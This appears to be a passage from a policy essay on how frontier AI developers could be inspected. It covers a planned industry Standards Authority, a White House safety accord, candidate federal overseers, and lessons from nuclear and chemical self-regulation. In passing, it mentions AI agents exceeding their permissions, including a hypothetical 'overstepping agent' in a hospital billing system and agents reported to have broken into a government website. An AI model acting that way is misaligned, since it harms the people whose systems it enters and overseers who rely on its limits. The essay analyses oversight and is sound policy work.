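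According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This is a weak starting point for delegation because the companies would have to build their organisation first, without knowing whether legal authority would follow.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began talking before 12 September, when Dario Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body inspired by Hassabis's proposal.

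On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- Support third-party testing of models before release.
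- Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations that employ them.

The third task could be especially useful because nobody has yet defined when a developer has broken a promise. The fourth resembles licensing inspectors. It would give the audited companies influence over who may audit them, so the board's independence would matter a great deal.

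The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the Authority to add its own. A developer might then have to submit the same model to both bodies, since nobody has settled how they would divide the work.

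Membership is undecided too. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, but could include them once their models reach a level of capability that the Authority would choose. Three companies could therefore decide when their competitors come under rules the three had written, which adds to the competition-law risk. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading American developers a "cartel", has written that everyone accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

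The biggest gap is enforcement. Stan reports that the companies modelled the Authority on FINRA but that its enforcement powers remain unspecified. Members could agree by contract to pay fines or delay releases, but a company that objected could probably leave.

The list of possible leaders is more reassuring about expertise than about independence. Candidates for the senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's senior AI adviser until June, who told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. METR would presumably want the Authority to recognise it as an evaluator, and Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to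 李, the group had not yet approached some of the people on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that new organisations of this kind may not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them mainly to respond to public concern. This criticism is hard to assess until the Authority publishes a rule or certifies an auditor. As of 4 December, neither the three companies nor any major news organisation appeared to have confirmed that the Authority had started work.

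### The White House accord

While the Authority was still only a plan, the administration obtained promises from a wider group of companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball calls a four-point safety plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

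The companies promised internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to reviews by an independent committee of the board. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, have not signed.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg described it as a start. Duball considers it a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

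The signatories met the president's new AI task force on 3 December and set the first deadlines. The table uses Reuters' quotations from the White House statement for every promise except the second. For that one, it uses Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which has the fuller wording. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the same statement.

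| Deadline | Promise | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | The companies "committed" |
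| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | The companies "will aim to" |

Public deadlines make broken promises easier to notice. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. But the promises are modest. By the end of December, the companies have to produce only a plan for the technical controls, which are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. None of the four deadlines is for completing an audit or publishing one. The statement also doesn't specify whether "minimum internal standards" means one standard for all six companies or a separate one for each.

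The audit promise has the same weakness as credit ratings and the Gujarat audits, because each company hires its own auditor. The timing is also awkward, since the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the body meant to set auditors' qualifications may not open until 2027. The companies could reasonably start with provisional auditors, but by the time the body opens, each will already have a contract with an auditor and perhaps a favourite. These auditors are separate from the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose access depends on other agreements.

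If an auditor hired under the accord found the overstepping agent's three failures, it could report them to the company, and the board committee might discuss them. The announced terms would not require anyone to tell the government or delay the release.

The next day, 4 December, the major AI companies gathered in Britain as the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions, published principles for responsible AI development, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). General principles may help companies agree on aims, but they do not establish a body to inspect those companies.

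### The possible public overseers

CAISI, the SEC and the president's task force are the obvious federal candidates to supervise an industry inspector, but none has the reserved powers the job requires.

CAISI has the most relevant experience, but it tests models only by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand a model, search a developer's records or stop a release.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June did not change this. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

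The 30-day review period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. In BGR's reading, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the government could see it some time before the public release. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

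The review has a narrower purpose than a general safety inspection. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the administration was concentrating on cybersecurity and national security. Under that approach, an agent that exceeded its permissions in a hospital's billing system might attract little attention. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by ARI, urged the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress and the public could examine it.

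The Commerce Department has one strong power, export control, but CAISI does not hold it. In June the department's export-control officials barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which was a blunt way to deal with a safety fault. Export controls would also be poorly suited to a danger that came from a developer's American staff using a model inside the company.

The SEC has long supervised FINRA, but it can register self-regulatory organisations only in the securities industry, so it could not recognise the Standards Authority in the same way. Congress would have to extend the SEC's authority and probably pay for technical staff.

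For now, the SEC can punish companies that mislead investors. This power could matter more as developers sell shares to the public. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus. The SEC could act if a developer falsely told investors that an auditor had approved its safeguards. But securities law would give the SEC no obvious way to stop the release of a dangerous agent if the developer had truthfully disclosed the danger.

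The Super Intelligence Force is the newest candidate. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls it the Super Intelligence task force. The group met the companies on 3 December. Trump chose Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, to head it. It can bring companies together, commission studies and advise the president, but Congress has not given it power to inspect or punish anyone. Officials on it keep any powers they have in their own agencies.

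| Possible overseer | What it can do now | What it would need from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test models that developers submit and publish voluntary guidance | A right of access, and power to overrule an inspector or hold a release |
| SEC | Supervise securities self-regulators and punish companies that mislead investors | Authority over AI safety and over an AI inspector |
| Super Intelligence Force | Convene companies, commission reports and advise the president | A permanent legal basis and any power to give binding orders |

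The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees the horseracing authority, might be able to enforce a small part of the accord. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that falsely claims in public to have hired an auditor, but probably not one that hires a lenient auditor. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

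The task force may settle some of these questions soon. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. If the 120 days began with the charter, they will end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last announced deadline.

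The task force could recommend an overseer by then, but only a statute could give that overseer compulsory access to developers and power over an industry inspector. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department some of these powers, though over private assessors rather than an industry body.

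## Whether a joint body could serve as the inspector

If Congress created an overseer, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be an obvious candidate for inspector. But it could do the job only if companies can police one another. Two American industries have tried this, nuclear power after 1979 and chemicals after 1989, with very different results.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

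On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and threatened every company that owned a reactor. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, the utilities' chief executives realised they could handle their problems better together than alone. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the industry pays for.

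INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people on loan from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching operators, questioning staff and reading records, then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

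INPO shares its ratings with the industry's leaders but not with the public. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each utility's latest rating by name. A chief executive with a bad plant had to sit through this in front of the other chief executives, whose businesses it endangered.

Insurance adds financial pressure. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks it is nearly impossible to insure an American plant outside INPO. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant.

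The NRC kept its powers to inspect and close plants and to fine their owners. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows why the government regulator's powers mattered. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's criticism had its greatest effect after the closure. It blamed the owner's senior management, and both the chairman and the president left the following year.

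### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. However, INPO's effect is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own head of strategy gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff.

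The safety record that the industry likes to cite is weaker evidence for INPO than it seems. Thirty years after the accident, an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from a commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years, but INPO did not exist for about the first 20 of those years. INPO and the NRC also failed to notice in time that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

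Much of INPO's advice saves utilities money, which is another advantage an AI inspector would lack. Recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility that follows good practice often earns more. An AI developer that delays a release to fix an agent may simply lose sales.

The newest reactor companies are less keen to join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Others said they might join, but a consultant who used to work at the NRC told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they have not yet seen its benefits. A new AI developer could easily see a joint body founded by its largest competitors the same way.

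The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The former official says that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. A private inspector's success can therefore become a reason to weaken the regulator that helped it succeed. An AI statute should set a minimum number of public re-inspections so that a few good years don't weaken the regulator in this way.

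### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. In 1989 its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that was mandatory for members and included more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours.

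In its first decade, the programme had almost no way to make members comply. Companies assessed their own progress and set their own targets, so a member could promise to reduce pollution without committing to a specific amount. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since each developer chooses its own limits.

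King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports that American law requires. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. From 1990, members' emissions improved more slowly than non-members', by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When the researchers instead looked at what happened as individual companies joined or left, they could not distinguish the effect of membership from zero. Neither test showed any benefit, but the results don't justify concluding that the programme made members worse.

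Another comparison allowed for the possibility that Responsible Care had improved the whole industry. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier.

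Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address a more basic problem, which is that companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that affected their pollution anyway. For each plant, they therefore used the characteristics of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. Political pressure on a factory in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join but should not directly change pollution at the owner's factory in Louisiana.

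They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found no reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable non-members. The average for all plants was falling by 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled more than a year of that decline. The method assumes that a company doesn't copy cleaner technology from one of its plants to another, which is questionable, but two studies with different methods both failed to find the promised improvement.

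The association had invited the public to "track us". PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) reports that a federation of campaign groups telephoned 187 member plants in 1998 with seven basic questions, and could not reach anyone to answer them at 72 of the plants. The campaigners wanted to embarrass the industry, but an invitation to check a company's conduct is of little use if the public cannot reach anyone to answer questions.

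An industry representative pointed out in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had by then replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about Responsible Care in its later form, but they do count against a programme in which members report on themselves and nobody punishes failure.

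### When self-policing changes conduct

INPO and Responsible Care differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for one across many industries. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that sites were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. The paper concludes that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

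The findings about threats and surveillance are compatible, because a company under close observation can still choose to make a promise, and it may take that promise more seriously than one officials extracted from it. Both findings are unfavorable for frontier developers, since no regulator has a right to inspect them regularly and they are planning their joint body amid hacking incidents, investigations and calls for regulation.

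The finding about poor compliers matters most for an inspector, because a voluntary body is likely to work best with developers that were already careful. A developer that hides incidents can join for the sake of its reputation and change very little.

### The argument from shared fate

Supporters of industry policing often argue that one company's accident harms all its competitors, so each has a reason to make the others behave. Rees's title refers to this situation. The argument is partly right, but Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the same situation invites free riding, because a company can benefit from the industry's good name while leaving the expensive work to others.

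Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose one of six developers could delay a release by a month to finish its safety work. The delay would cost it $500 million in sales but reduce the chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. An accident would cost each of the six $20 billion through lost customers and new restrictions.

The delay would save the developer $200 million on average, less than it costs, so the developer would release anyway. All six developers together would save $1.2 billion, so the industry as a whole would want the delay. A joint inspector with real power could therefore make all the developers better off. This collective-action problem is central to Lawfare's case for a supervised self-regulatory organisation.

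A joint body can work as the inspector only if an accident at one company hurts the whole industry. This happened in nuclear power, where the 2011 Fukushima accident stopped an expected revival of reactor building in the United States. Chemical companies also suffered from one another's accidents, because most people could not tell the companies apart.

The evidence from AI is mixed, but developers probably share the burden of new laws more than the loss of customers. After OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, Australia proposed duties for every frontier developer. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers over a series of such incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. But the June export controls applied only to Anthropic's models, and its customers could switch to a rival.

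Rivalry makes the bargain harder to keep. Suppose $400 million of the delayed developer's lost sales were split equally among its five competitors. Each would gain $80 million in sales even if it did nothing for safety. The competitors would have a reason to vote for strict treatment of a rival and lenient treatment of themselves. American utilities rarely faced this temptation when they founded INPO, because regulation limited competition between them. The utilities could also share information about operating problems freely, whereas an AI developer's incident log may reveal valuable research.

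City Journal describes AI companies as "wired for competition, not collaboration", but argues that political hostility to AI now gives them an urgent reason to work together. That may be enough for them to set up an organisation. Keeping it strict would be harder, because companies would be tempted to release first with every new model.

The companies must also roughly agree about the danger. If a developer's managers believe that the month's delay would reduce the risk by only 0.05 of a percentage point, the saving to all six falls to $60 million, and the delay looks like a waste. Industry leaders do disagree. Dario Amodei wants developers to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang reportedly opposed even the draft order for a new regulator. Utilities also argued about the cost of safety, but a recent reactor meltdown had shown all of them the danger.

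The small number of developers would help a joint body a little. King and Lenox explain that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common interest to pay more than their share. A developer that fears a catastrophe might fund better tests for everyone, but it cannot make its competitors accept the results.

Even if developers acted together, they would count only their own losses. If the accident also did $100 billion of damage to other people, the month's delay would save those people $1 billion on average, but no developer has a financial reason to consider that saving. The losses developers share can therefore explain why they would pay for an inspector, but don't ensure that the inspector would be as strict as the public needs.

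### Objections and replies

Several critics think an industry body would be too lenient. Fortune (2026) quotes a technology analyst who says self-regulation leads to conflicts of interest and "is not viable". It also reports an outside analysis that identified at least 13 brokerages whose records should have earned them FINRA's label for problem firms. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. This criticism is too sweeping, because INPO shows that an inspector funded by its industry can be demanding, although INPO worked alongside a strong regulator.

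**A joint body could displace the law.** Le360 reports that Senator Bernie Sanders believes humanity's future requires binding international rules, not voluntary industry standards. City Journal supports self-regulation but quotes law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt it partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of the chemical association's confidential documents that reached the same conclusion about Responsible Care.

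Supporters reply that the realistic alternative may be no oversight. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* expects industry self-regulation to become a main form of American AI governance in the near term, because federal policy changes with each president and state laws conflict. The Washington Examiner adds that frontier AI develops faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. These are good reasons to start a voluntary programme now, but not to let it replace state laws. Developers could show good faith by agreeing not to use the programme as an argument against binding laws.

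**A joint body could shut out competitors.** Aidan Gomez of Cohere told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone and that many other people need a say. AI Central argues that the signatories of the White House accord already have safety teams and board committees, while smaller companies and developers of open models would have to build them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

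Hassabis's plan partly answers this by exempting start-ups and academic projects. It doesn't settle who sets the threshold, and a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would exclude even safe open models. Gomez's objection is stronger against rules his competitors write than against tests that any competent laboratory could pass. A public overseer could adopt such tests and reject rules that mainly protect the body's founders. It should also hear from companies outside the body before approving anything.

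**A member could leave the joint body.** The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* replies that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. But a developer that openly withdraws its promises before its next release would be much harder to punish for deception.

Private pressure could discourage developers from leaving the joint body. INPO can rely on insurers for such pressure, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes self-regulators that use membership, certification and access to markets as sanctions. Hospitals might refuse to buy uncertified agents, or insurers might charge more to cover them. But a developer that uses its best models only internally has no customers for them to lose. The article identifies competition law as the main limit on such pressure.

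### Scoring the planned Authority

The table compares the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI with the two older bodies. A score of 2 means strong, 1 partial and 0 weak. The scores are judgements, and the last column reflects what was public in early December 2026.

| Test | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2: every US utility with a nuclear plant | 1: about a third of chemical plants | 1: three founders; Meta and many open-model developers probably left out at first |
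| Access | 2: inspectors visit each plant | 0: members assessed themselves | Unknown: it may test models or leave this to others |
| Sanctions | 1: ratings shown to peers, and pressure from insurers | 0: nobody expelled for poor performance | Unknown: no powers announced |
| Independence | 1: professional inspectors, but utilities pay for them | 0: chemical executives ran the board | Unknown: no confirmed board or funding rules |
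| Reporting to an overseer | 1: it has sometimes shown the NRC its findings | 0: reports went to the trade association | 0: no duty announced |
| Overseer's powers | 2: the NRC can inspect and close a plant | 1: regulators could punish illegal pollution, but not breaches of the codes | 0: no overseer planned |

INPO gets only partial scores for sanctions, independence and reporting. It could manage with these weaknesses because the NRC could inspect the same plants and close them. The Authority would have no such regulator to back it up, so it would need to be stronger than INPO on all three tests, but its details are not yet known.

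The founders could easily settle two of the unknowns. They could publish a membership agreement that states what inspectors may see and what happens to a member that refuses access. They could also name the board and disclose each director's financial interests. Until they do, the Authority looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, although it could still come to resemble either.

### The minimum changes

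The Authority would need five changes to become a delegated inspector:

- The law requires every developer above a public threshold to accept inspection, and a developer cannot escape by resigning.
- The Authority employs inspectors or assigns them, and they can examine internal models, original records and staff.
- Most of its board has no financial interest in a developer, and no developer can withhold its share of the budget.
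- Inspectors report serious findings to a public overseer the same day, even if no existing standard covers them.
- The overseer has enough technical staff to repeat inspections, and it can change the rules, hold a release and take the work back.

If the Authority only wrote standards and approved auditors, it could still be useful, but someone else would have to inspect the developers. A good board would not make up for the lack of an overseer, because it would have no legal way to stop a developer that had left.

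The companies could make some of these changes by contract before Congress acts. They could give inspectors access, appoint an independent majority and promise to send serious findings to CAISI. They could also require a year's notice from any member that wants to leave. This would be longer than the 30-day review, so a developer could not resign to avoid an awkward result. The companies would need advice on competition law before agreeing to any penalty.

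In the case of the overstepping agent, CAISI would then learn of the 3 failures on day 0. The developer could still release the agent on day 30, because only a statute, not a contract between companies, could give a government agency the power to stop it. The founders have some reason to support a statute, since they originally wanted a body with federal oversight, and Thomas reports that Google had already adopted the FINRA model in its June proposal.
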